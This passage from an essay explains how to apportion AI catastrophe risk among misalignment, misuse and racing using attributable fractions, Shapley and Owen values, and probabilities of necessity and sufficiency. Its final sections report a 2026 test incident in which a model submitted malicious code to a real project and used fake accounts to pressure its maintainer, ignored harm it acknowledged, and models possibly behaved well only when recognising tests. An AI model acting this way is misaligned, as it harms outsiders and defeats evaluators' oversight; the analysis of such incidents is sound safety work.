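An attributable fraction measures the effect of removing one factor while all the others stay in place. If developers had already learned to prevent misalignment, ending an AI race would prevent fewer catastrophes, because many of those that needed the race also needed misalignment. The sequential attributable fraction measures what a removal achieves at a given point in such a sequence. It is the further proportion of the original risk prevented by removing a factor after certain others are already gone:

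sequential attributable fraction = proportion prevented by removing the factor and the earlier ones − proportion prevented by removing only the earlier ones

The epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed the measure in 1995. In one of their examples, which Mason and Tu repeat, removing smoking would prevent 41.2% of cases of chronic cough, and removing both smoking and dust at work would prevent 51.2%. Dust therefore has a sequential attributable fraction of 10% when it is removed after smoking.

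A forecaster could remove the three factors from the hundred futures in six orders. The table shows how many further catastrophes each removal prevents.

| Order of removal | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, racing | 55 | 40 | 0 | 95 |
| Misalignment, racing, misuse | 55 | 20 | 20 | 95 |
| Misuse, misalignment, racing | 55 | 40 | 0 | 95 |
| Misuse, racing, misalignment | 20 | 40 | 35 | 95 |
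| Racing, misalignment, misuse | 20 | 20 | 55 | 95 |
| Racing, misuse, misalignment | 20 | 20 | 55 | 95 |
| **Average** | **37.5** | **30** | **27.5** | **95** |

Each line adds up to 95, because removing all three factors always leaves the 5 futures that needed none of them. Racing gets 55 when it is removed first and 0 when it is removed last. It gets 0 because every catastrophe in the example that needed racing also needed misalignment or misuse, so removing those two has already prevented them all.

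Misalignment is credited with 55 futures if it is removed before racing and 20 if it is removed after. Removing misuse first doesn't change misalignment's figure, but only because two effects cancel. Misalignment loses credit for the 10 futures in which catastrophe required both misalignment and misuse, and gains credit for the 10 in which either was enough, since removing misalignment prevents those only if misuse has already been removed.

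Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, point out that if only one order of removal were possible, its sequential fractions would be the correct way to divide the total. If several orders are possible, they suggest giving more weight to the plausible ones. For example, a forecaster might be sure that protection against misuse will come first, and think misalignment and racing equally likely to come next. Averaging the two orders that begin with misuse gives 40 to misuse, 37.5 to misalignment and 17.5 to racing.

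### Averaging over every order

A forecaster who finds no order more plausible than another can average all six, as in the last line of the table. Epidemiologists call the results average attributable fractions. They are also Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount they add to the earnings when they join, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the factors are the members, and prevented catastrophes are the earnings.

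Let v(S) be the number of catastrophes prevented by removing a set of factors S. With n factors in all, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the second is what removing i then adds. For racing, the sum has four terms:

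(1/3 × 55) + (1/6 × 20) + (1/6 × 35) + (1/3 × 0) = 27.5

These are for removing racing first, after misalignment, after misuse, and after both.

One can also work out the shares row by row. In the 35 futures that needed both misalignment and racing, the factor removed first gets the credit. Each is removed first in half of the orders, so each gets 17.5. In the 10 futures where either misalignment or misuse was enough, the factor removed second gets the credit, so each gets 5. The split can be unequal when a row involves three factors. If a catastrophe needed misalignment and either misuse or racing, misalignment would get two thirds of the credit and the others a sixth each.

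With two causes, the Shapley value is the same as the rule that Luo and colleagues apply to smoking and asbestos. Among workers with both exposures, removing smoking would prevent 85% of lung cancers if smoking were removed first and 18% if asbestos were removed first. Luo and colleagues assign smoking the average, 52%.

Their data don't show how many cancers needed both exposures and how many needed only one or the other, but this doesn't affect the result because the unknown number cancels out of the formula. Shapley values have the same advantage in the hundred futures. They depend only on how many catastrophes each combination of removals would prevent, so a forecaster doesn't need to know in how many futures the catastrophe needed both misalignment and misuse and in how many either was enough.

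The disadvantage is that a Shapley value need not match the effect of any actual removal. Racing's value is 27.5, but removing racing prevents 55, 35, 20 or 0 catastrophes, depending on which factors have already been removed. Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, therefore proposes reporting how much a factor's contribution varies across the orders of removal. The standard deviation is 10 catastrophes for misuse, 17.5 for misalignment and 23 for racing. In Kargin's example, a study of heart attacks, smoking had a Shapley value of 21% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Kargin treats this variation like a sampling error and tests whether each factor's share is statistically significant. But the variation would be just as large with perfect data, since it comes from the interactions between the factors.

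### Shapley's axioms, for players and for causes

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other method of division satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give them these names:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what the whole group achieves.
- **Nullity:** a member who never adds anything to any group gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two members who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
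- **Linearity:** if the total is the sum of two parts, dividing each part and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the total.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms don't have to hold in every imaginable problem to lead to the Shapley value. They need to apply only to the problem in hand, smaller versions of it with some members left out, and sums and differences of these. Narrowing the range of problems therefore does little to help anyone who wants different shares, and they have to reject one of the axioms instead.

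Efficiency makes sense for a team because the earnings are a fixed sum, so paying one member more leaves less for the rest. But crediting misalignment with 55 prevented catastrophes doesn't leave fewer for racing. For causes, efficiency is a reasonable requirement when there is something limited to divide, such as compensation, but otherwise it mainly makes the shares easier to present.

Nullity is harder to dispute, although it gives no credit to a cause that only brings harm forward within the period of the forecast. But Shapley values give credit to redundant causes. The essay *Shapley values*, which argues that they are better than counterfactual measures, gives the example of ten people who each copy a harmful AI model and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage. No one person could have prevented it by holding back, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero,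 but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the damage. This equal division seems right if we don't know who was first, but if we do, it assigns as much harm to the tenth person, whose copy made no difference, as to the first.

Symmetry is a principle of fairness, but there is no need to be fair to causes. It gives misalignment and racing equal shares of the futures that required both, but people often have reasons to divide responsibility unequally. Luo and colleagues describe a 2011 case about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in which workplace exposure had raised the claimant's risk by only about 18%. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held the workplace exposure fully responsible. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that assigns more blame to negligent exposure at work than to smoking. Using the same incidence rates, this rule raises asbestos's share of the lung cancers from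 46% to between 56% and 57%.

Linearity arguably suits causes better than it suits players. What happens in one game may change how people play another, but one possible future has no effect on another. We can therefore divide the credit within each future and add up the results. Linearity also lets a forecaster torn between two sets of estimates average the shares, provided the shares are in percentage points of risk and not percentages of two different totals.

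### Use in epidemiology

Cox brought the approach into risk analysis in 1985 with *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, which uses game theory to derive from three axioms of "risk accounting" a way to divide risk among interacting factors. Eide and Gefeller proposed average attributable fractions in 1995, and Gefeller and Matthias Land published an explicitly game-theoretic version in 1997. In 2021, climate scientists proposed a method for separating the effects of several factors. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that this method is identical to the Shapley value.

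Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, applied the method to ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked blood vessel. Their data came from INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke patients and healthy people in 32 countries. They estimated that removing ten risk factors would prevent 88.6% of these strokes, and divided the total in two ways.

| Risk factor | Average attributable fraction | If indirect effects are ignored |
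|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Physical inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Blood lipids | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Diet | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Heart conditions | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Stress | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Exercise also lowers blood pressure and improves other risk factors. The last column is calculated as if people who became active got none of these benefits, so inactivity's share is too small. Earlier methods usually made this mistake. To correct it, Ferguson and colleagues diagrammed which factors affect which others, then simulated the whole population again after each removal. They warn that the results are only as good as the diagram, which is at best a rough approximation.

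A forecaster who makes the same mistake, forgetting that ending the race would also make misalignment less common, can rank racing and misalignment in the wrong order. In the 6% example from the previous section, removing racing first prevents 70% of the risk, and then removing misalignment prevents another 13%. In the opposite order, removing misalignment prevents 67% and removing racing another 17%. The Shapley values are 43% for racing and 40% for misalignment, but the forecaster would get 33% for racing and 50% for misalignment.

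The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors can be removed in about 3.6 million orders, so the stroke study used a random sample of 10,000. For an example with 25 genetic variants, Ferguson and colleagues (2016) found that sampling 1,000 orders took about two minutes on a desktop computer, while the exact calculation would have taken more than three years. For AI forecasts, computing time is a minor problem compared with the number of judgements needed. With three factors, a forecaster must estimate the effects of 7 combinations of removals. With ten, there are 1,023 combinations and no data for estimating their effects.

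### Splitting one factor into two

The members of a team are separate people, but a forecaster has to decide what counts as one cause. Racing, for example, could be split into racing between companies and racing between states. Suppose all 55 futures that needed racing needed both kinds. After the split, the 35 that also needed misalignment have three necessary factors instead of two, so misalignment's share of them falls from a half to a third, and the combined share of the two kinds of racing rises to two thirds.

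Splitting racing into two kinds lowers misalignment's Shapley value from 37.5 to 31.7 and raises racing's combined value from 27.5 to 36.7. Racing goes from the smallest of the three causes to the largest, although nothing in the world has changed. If either kind of racing would have been enough in those futures, the split instead raises misalignment's value and lowers racing's.

| How the forecaster lists racing | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing, combined |
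|---|---|---|---|
| As one factor | 37.5 | 30 | 27.5 |
| As two factors, both necessary | 31.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| As two factors, either one enough | 43.3 | 33.3 | 18.3 |

The attributable fraction for racing as a whole stays at 55% in all three cases, because getting rid of every kind of racing would always prevent 55 catastrophes.

The essay *Shapley values* acknowledges this problem in an example about vaccination. A government vaccinates 30% of a state's 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one agent, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, even though the charity sent the same reminders and the same people were vaccinated.

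### Grouped and asymmetric values

One remedy is to put the two kinds of racing in a group and average only over orders in which the members of a group come one after the other. The result is the Owen value, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025) describe in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* as a well-known rule for dividing a total among players who belong to groups. It gives 13.75 to each kind of racing, or 27.5 together, and returns misalignment's share to 37.5. The forecaster can then divide racing as finely as they like without changing the shares of the other causes.

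But the forecaster still has to choose the groups. Someone interested in what companies do wrong might group company racing with misalignment and leave state racing by itself. If both kinds of racing are necessary, misalignment then gets 28.75. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, also study two versions of the Owen value that weight groups by their size, which would make the number of parts affect the shares again.

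Frye and colleagues give up symmetry instead. They wanted to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, so their factors are pieces of information about a person or thing. If two pieces of information each completely determine the other, they are interchangeable for prediction, and symmetry divides the credit equally between them. Frye and colleagues argue that one might want to give all the credit to whichever comes first in the causal chain. Their asymmetric Shapley values satisfy the other three axioms but can weight some orders more than others.

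They tested this on a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they included only orders in which age, sex, race and native country came before everything else, sex had the largest value, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also used. The software package *shapr* (2025), for R and Python, can do this calculation when users specify only part of the causal order.

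For the hundred futures, a forecaster who believes that racing causes misalignment might include only orders in which racing goes first. Frye and colleagues call this the distal approach, because it favours root causes. They also describe a proximate approach, which puts effects before their causes and so favours immediate causes.

| Orders included | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
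| All six | 37.5 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Racing before misalignment | 20 | 26.7 | 48.3 |
| Racing before misalignment and misuse | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| Misalignment before racing | 55 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Misalignment and misuse before racing | 55 | 40 | 0 |

If racing comes before both of the others, its parts still get a total of 55 when it is split in two. But knowing the causal order doesn't determine the shares. Two forecasters who agree that racing causes misalignment could give racing 48.3 or 6.7, depending on whether they favor root causes or immediate ones.

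### The product formula

Some researchers want only the total effect of removing several factors and have only their separate attributable fractions. They often use a product formula:

joint attributable fraction = 1 − (1 − AF₁) × (1 − AF₂) × … × (1 − AFₙ)

Here AF₁ to AFₙ are the attributable fractions of the n factors. In *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene*, Prüss-Ustün, Wolf and colleagues (2019) used this formula to combine the effects of unsafe drinking water, poor sanitation and unwashed hands. They estimated that the three together accounted for 829,000 diarrhoea deaths in 2016, 60% of the total.

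The formula can never give more than 100%. It assumes that removing a factor cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, whichever other factors have already been removed. This is exactly true of the two-factor table, where removing misalignment always cuts the risk by 80% and removing racing always cuts it by 50%. The formula correctly gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% for removing both.

For the hundred futures, the formula gives 1 − 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 88%, but the correct figure is 95%. Most of the error comes from how it combines misalignment and misuse. Removing misuse prevents 40% of all the catastrophes, and the formula applies the same 40% to the 45 that remain without misalignment. Removing misuse would actually prevent 40 of those 45, or 89%. The formula can also give too high a figure. For misalignment and racing, it gives 80%, but removing both would prevent 75%.

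### Causal-pie weights

The weights that Chen and Lee applied to lung cancer avoid dividing the interactions among the factors, because each kind of causal pie has its own share. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, extend the method to whole populations in which only some people have each exposure. For two exposures, the weights are:

- first exposure alone: (proportion with the first exposure) × (rate with it alone − rate with neither) / overall rate
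- second exposure alone: (proportion with the second exposure) × (rate with it alone − rate with neither) / overall rate
- both together: (proportion with both) × (rate with both − rate with the first alone − rate with the second alone + rate with neither) / overall rate
- other causes: (rate with neither) / overall rate

One example is oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, many of whom smoke, chew betel quid (a stimulant containing areca nut) or do both. The weights are 19.7% for smoking alone, 18.5% for betel quid alone, 27.1% for the two together and 34.7% for other causes. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths (18.5% plus 27.1%). Unlike Shapley values, the weights both add up to 100% and show what share of deaths removing each cause would prevent.

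The method assumes that no exposure is ever protective, that each kind of pie is completed at the same rate whatever a person's other exposures, that nobody completes two kinds at the same moment, and that the population is stable. Lee and Wu say all these assumptions are difficult to check. They use rates instead of risks because a person is unlikely to complete two pies in the same instant, even if they would have completed both within the same decade.

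For the hundred futures, the weights depend on what happened in the 10 where either misalignment or misuse was enough. If each struck first in five of them, the weights are:

- misalignment alone: 15
- misuse alone: 15
- misalignment and racing: 35
- misuse and racing: 20
- misalignment and misuse: 10
- other causes: 5

Racing has no weight of its own, which fits an amplifying condition. Giving it a single figure requires dividing the 35 and the 20. Dividing them equally, along with the 10 for misalignment and misuse, gives the Shapley values again. If the misaligned system had struck first in all 10 futures, misalignment alone would have a weight of 20, and its total after equal division would be 42.5 instead of 37.5.

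Every added factor doubles the number of weights. Lee and Wu apply a simplified version to five causes of oesophageal cancer, whose attributable fractions add up to 115.8%. The resulting 32 weights assign 41.9% of deaths to the five factors acting alone, 32.7% to 26 interactions and 25.4% to other causes. This version needs only the five attributable fractions, which it multiplies together as in the product formula, assuming that the exposures are independent and that their effects multiply. With the attributable fractions from the hundred futures, it would assign about 15% of the catastrophes to racing alone, although none of them needed only racing.

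Lee and Wu leave open how the factors in an interaction should share its weight. One possibility is to divide it in proportion to each factor's separate effect. In the two-factor table, misalignment alone adds 4 percentage points of risk, racing alone adds 1 and the interaction adds another 4. An equal division of the interaction gives misalignment a total of 6 points and racing 3, while a proportional division gives them 7.2 and 1.8. In the hundred futures, racing causes no catastrophes by itself, so a proportional division would give it no credit for any of the 55 catastrophes that needed it. Axioms can support rules other than equal division. Feldman (2007) derives two rules from elementary axioms, one that treats all orders as equally likely and one in which a factor's expected share equals the probability that it is the most important.

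## Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Shapley values divide the risk across many possible futures among its causes. After something has gone wrong, people usually ask whether that one event would have happened without a particular factor. In 1999 Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for such questions. Let X be 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Y₁ is what Y would be if someone made the factor present, and Y₀ is what Y would be if someone made it absent.

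- **Probability of necessity (PN):** given that the factor was present and the catastrophe happened, the probability that it would not have happened without the factor. PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** given that the factor was absent and no catastrophe happened, the probability that introducing the factor would have produced one. PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):** the probability that a catastrophe would happen with the factor and would not happen without it. PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

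In Rothman's terms, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that some causal pie is missing only the factor in question, so that adding the factor completes it.

### Working from the two-factor table

The two-factor risk table gives a 10% risk with both misalignment and racing and a 2% risk with racing alone. Suppose a race is under way, and treat misalignment as the cause. There are four kinds of future, depending on whether a catastrophe would occur with a misaligned system and whether one would occur with an aligned system. The last two columns show two ways to divide 1,000 futures among these four kinds.

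| What would happen | Futures if misalignment never prevents a catastrophe | Futures if it prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with either system | 20 | 0 |
| Catastrophe only with a misaligned system | 80 | 100 |
| Catastrophe only with an aligned system | 0 | 20 |
| No catastrophe with either system | 900 | 880 |

Both columns match the risk table, with 100 catastrophes if every system is misaligned and 20 if every system is aligned.

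In the "never prevents" column, 80 of the 100 catastrophes with misaligned systems would not have happened with aligned ones, so the probability of necessity is 80%. With aligned systems, 980 futures are safe, and misalignment would have produced a catastrophe in 80 of them. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 80/980, or about 8%. Misalignment makes the difference in 80 of all 1,000 futures, so the probability of both together is 8%, or 8 percentage points of risk. If r₁ is the risk with the factor and r₀ the risk without it, the formulas are:

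PN = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

PS = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

PNS = r₁ − r₀

The formula for necessity is the attributable fraction in a world where the factor is always present. The formula for sufficiency is one minus the survival ratio that Sheps proposed, here 1 − 90/98.

These formulas require two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning that futures with misaligned systems are otherwise like futures with aligned ones. If misaligned systems were more common where governments were weak, the futures with misaligned systems might have faced a 4% risk even if their systems had been aligned. The probability of necessity would then be (10% − 4%) / 10% = 60%.

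The other assumption is that the factor never prevents a catastrophe. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, derived limits that hold without it:

(larger of 0 and r₁ − r₀) ≤ PNS ≤ (smaller of r₁ and 1 − r₀)

Dividing both limits by r₁ gives the range for the probability of necessity, and dividing them by 1 − r₀ gives the range for the probability of sufficiency. In the example, the probability that misalignment is both necessary and sufficient is between 8% and 10%, the probability of necessity is between 80% and 100%, and the probability of sufficiency is between about 8.2% and 10.2%. The upper limits correspond to the last column of the table, where misalignment prevents all 20 catastrophes that would have happened with aligned systems and causes 100 others. The attributable fraction is 80% in both columns because it depends only on the net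 change in the number of catastrophes.

Knowing more about the causes can narrow these ranges, though no calculation from the two risks alone can. For instance, a forecaster sure that misalignment would prevent at most 10 of those 20 catastrophes could narrow the range for necessity to between 80% and 90%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this idea for cases where researchers know only part of the causal structure.

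### Necessary but rarely sufficient

*Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and hits a person a kilometre away. Without the shot, the victim would almost certainly have been unharmed, so the probability of necessity is close to 100%. But a shot like this hardly ever hits anyone, so the probability of sufficiency is close to zero. If the risk of injury were 1 in 1,000 with the shot and 1 in a million without it, the probability of necessity would be 99.9% and the probability of sufficiency 0.1%.

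The probability of necessity depends on the ratio between the risks with and without the factor, while the probability of sufficiency depends mostly on the risk with the factor. A factor that raises a risk from 90% to 100% has a probability of necessity of 10% and a probability of sufficiency of 100%.

The failure of any one of Cappelen and colleagues' four layers of protection resembles the gunshot. Each failure is always necessary for destruction. Suppose each layer independently has a 50% chance of holding. If AI systems' goals are harmless, making them hostile destroys humanity only if the other three layers also fail, which has a probability of 12.5%.

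Neither probability is a share of the risk. In the two-factor table with both factors present, the probabilities of necessity equal the attributable fractions, 80% for misalignment and 50% for racing, so they sum to 130%. The probabilities of sufficiency are about 8% for misalignment when there is a race and 5% for racing when systems are misaligned. Their sum would be even less meaningful, because they describe different futures.

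### Explaining an event and introducing a hazard

Necessity is the natural measure for explaining a past event, because we already know that the factor was present and the harm occurred. Hannart and colleagues note that courts reason this way. In a civil case, the probability that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's action must exceed 50%. A person whose shot hit someone would be liable, however unlikely it was to hit. Some courts have required that an exposure at least double the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%, even if the exposure sometimes prevents harm.

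Sufficiency is the measure to use when a new hazard enters a world that has been safe without it. Tian and Pearl use invented data on a painkiller to show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. In a randomised experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. When people chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

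Mr A chose to take the drug and died. The probability of necessity is 100%, although the experiment alone suggests 2/16, or 12.5%. If nobody had taken the drug, 14 people per 1,000 would have died, or 28 of the 2,000 who chose for themselves. The 28 people who avoided the drug and died account for all of these deaths, so both users who died would have survived without it. In this invented population, the terminally ill had all avoided the drug.

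Mr B avoided the drug, survived and is thinking of starting it. If everyone took it, 32 of the 2,000 would die, including 30 of the current non-users. If the drug would not have saved any of the 28 non-users who died, only 2 of these 30 deaths would be among the 972 non-users who survived without it, a risk of 0.2%. If it would have saved all 28, all 30 deaths would be among those 972, a risk of 3.1%. Mr B's risk is between these figures, and neither study gives it directly.

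Hannart and colleagues say that policymakers should usually care more about sufficiency, because they want a policy that reliably achieves its aim. This is consistent with using necessity to judge whether removing a hazard would have worked, because a remedy is sufficient exactly when the hazard it removes was necessary. Given a misaligned system and a catastrophe, the probability that alignment would have been enough for safety is the same as the probability that misalignment was necessary for the catastrophe.

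A policymaker deciding in advance doesn't know whether a catastrophe will occur, so neither condition applies. If misalignment never prevents a catastrophe, the expected benefit of replacing a misaligned system with an aligned one equals the probability of both necessity and sufficiency, which is 8 percentage points in the example.

### Two causes that are each enough

Like the attributable fraction, the probability of necessity fails when causes are redundant. If a misaligned system and a human attacker are both present, and each is certain to cause a catastrophe on its own, both have a probability of necessity of zero.

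The probability of sufficiency works better here. Adding either danger to a safe future that has neither would always cause a catastrophe, so each danger's probability of sufficiency is 100%. In a milder example, each danger has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | Risk with an aligned system | Risk with a misaligned system | Necessity of misalignment | Sufficiency of misalignment |
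|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attacker** | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| **Attacker present** | 50% | 75% | 33% | 50% |

The attacker reduces the necessity of misalignment from 100% to 33% but leaves its sufficiency at 50%. Tian and Pearl note that the formula for sufficiency matches what the psychologist Patricia Cheng calls "causal power", the effect a cause would have if all other causes were suppressed. A forecaster can therefore estimate the sufficiency of misalignment without knowing how common attackers are, provided the two dangers act independently.

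Like the attributable fraction, neither probability shows which danger actually caused the catastrophe. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that both probabilities are too crude for events with several stages, and that a better definition of causation would have to include the steps between cause and effect.

### When AI also prevents catastrophes

The assumption that a factor never prevents a catastrophe is doubtful for AI. Even misalignment could prevent some, since an aligned system might carry out a terrorist's instructions and a misaligned one might not. The assumption is much harder to defend if the factor is advanced AI itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos 5 model to an invitation-only programme for defensive cyber security. The skills that make such a model useful for defence could also help an attacker.

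Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2% without advanced AI and 3% with it. If AI never prevents an attack, the probability that it was necessary for an attack that occurred is 33%. If AI instead prevents all the attacks that make up the 2% and causes a different 3%, that probability is 100%. The true value could be anywhere between the two. If the risk is 2% either way, the range is 0% to 100%, since AI might have no effect or might replace every old catastrophe with a new one.

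In this example, someone deciding whether to deploy AI needs the net change in risk, which doesn't depend on the assumption, while someone assigning blame after an attack needs the probability of necessity, which depends on it heavily. Defining the factor more narrowly can help because "attackers have advanced AI" seems less likely to prevent catastrophes than "advanced AI exists", although the narrower factor still needs its own risk estimates.

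Tian and Pearl also give a partial test of the assumption that a factor never prevents harm. If the assumption is true, the current risk can't be lower than the risk with the factor removed everywhere, or higher than the risk with the factor present everywhere. Estimates that break this rule contradict the assumption, but estimates that obey it don't prove it.

### Replaying the July 2026 test incident

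Researchers can rerun an AI system from a saved point and change one condition at a time, which they cannot do with a catastrophe. Researchers reran models this way after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute found that models in a hacking exercise had acted against people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

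According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute as accepting that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

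Internet access is a real example of a condition that was necessary but not usually sufficient. Mythos 5 could not have affected real people outside the exercise without it, so its probability of necessity was essentially 100%. The model took actions that affected outsiders in 9 of the 43 runs where it had access, which suggests a probability of sufficiency of about 21%. This second estimate applies only to that model, in that exercise, with the safeguards off.

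*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the other conditions by editing the summary of earlier work that a model uses to continue a long task. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and made further changes. The model then continued the task with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers counted both attempted attacks and preparation for them.

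| Condition | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | Added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person | No change; Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications |
| Explicit prohibition | Added an instruction not to attack, along with the 16 clarifications | It continued in 3 of 25 replays |
| The model | Gave the task to other models | Most sometimes continued, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did |
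| Safeguards against hacking | Left them off throughout | Unknown |

The prohibition made by far the largest difference for Mythos 5. Among replays with all 16 clarifications, the rate of attack was 100% without a prohibition and 12% with one. The probability that the missing prohibition was necessary is therefore 88%. Because every replay without a prohibition led to an attack, the upper and lower limits are both 88%, even without assuming that a missing prohibition never prevents an attack. But with only 25 replays, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 70% to 97%.

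The 88% also may not apply to the original incident, because the model had none of the 16 clarifications then and a prohibition might have done less without them. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that testers would often put such a rule in the model's instructions, where it might have worked better than in a summary.

The clarifications had no visible effect on the attacks, so the lack of that information was apparently not necessary for them. A false belief about the maintainer may still have been necessary, because giving the model information doesn't always change its beliefs. Even after the clarifications, Mythos 5 sometimes stated that the maintainer was simulated, often on weak grounds, such as a file showing only that the project used AI coding tools. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which favoured conclusions that let it continue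 the task. If so, its claim that the maintainer was simulated may have been more a result of continuing the attack than a reason for it. In many replays, the model attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm a real person.

Replacing the model is the closest test of whether misalignment was necessary, but the result depends on the replacement, so "without misalignment" is imprecise until the replacement is specified. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If neither replacement would ever attack where Mythos 5 would not, the probability that using Mythos 5 was necessary for an attack is 47% when Astra is the replacement and over 99% when Mythos 5.1 is.

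The lower rates also don't prove that the newer models are better aligned. Later Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test, and they may have behaved well for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from this awareness. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

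The researchers chose which replays got the prohibition, so confounding can't explain the difference, as it could with most evidence about causes. But the replays started when the model was about to attack, so they can't show which earlier conditions led it to that plan. They also can't show whether the usual safeguards would have stopped the model, because those were never on. And we can't use replays of a failed attack on one software project to estimate how necessary misalignment would be for a catastrophe.

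### Extreme weather

Climate scientists run a climate model many times with and without human greenhouse gas emissions. They use the probability of a heatwave with the emissions, p₁, and the probability without them, p₀, to calculate the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − p₀/p₁. This equals the probability of necessity under the same two assumptions. Hannart and colleagues note that confounding is not a problem here, because the modellers set the emissions themselves and nothing in the simulated climate can change them.

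Hannart and colleagues also discuss the objection that nobody can say emissions caused a particular weather event, because every weather event has many causes. They argue that this objection is hard to answer without defining "cause". It is no longer convincing if "cause" is defined using the probability of necessity, because several causes can each be necessary for the same heatwave.

Reporting both probabilities prevents the common mistake of reading a high probability of necessity as a high probability of sufficiency. Suppose emissions raise the chance of an extreme heatwave in a given summer from 0.1% to 1%. The probability of necessity is 90%, but the probability of sufficiency is only 0.9%. If a heatwave happened with the emissions, it probably would not have happened without them, but adding emissions to a summer with neither emissions nor a heatwave would rarely have produced one.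 If the event is instead a warm summer, and emissions raise its probability from 50% to 75%, the probability of necessity falls to 33% and the probability of sufficiency rises to 50%.

The result therefore depends on how researchers define the event, and they often choose the threshold after seeing what happened. *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2020) goes further and combines rainfall measurements to maximize the probabilities of causation, which can reveal human influence that a single measurement would miss. A forecaster who defined AI catastrophe this way could make almost any favoured factor look more necessary, so the definition should come before the estimates. The event can also be gradual. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* applies the same approach to changes over decades, which are closer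 to a gradual loss of human control than a heatwave is.

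## What "if alignment were solved" means

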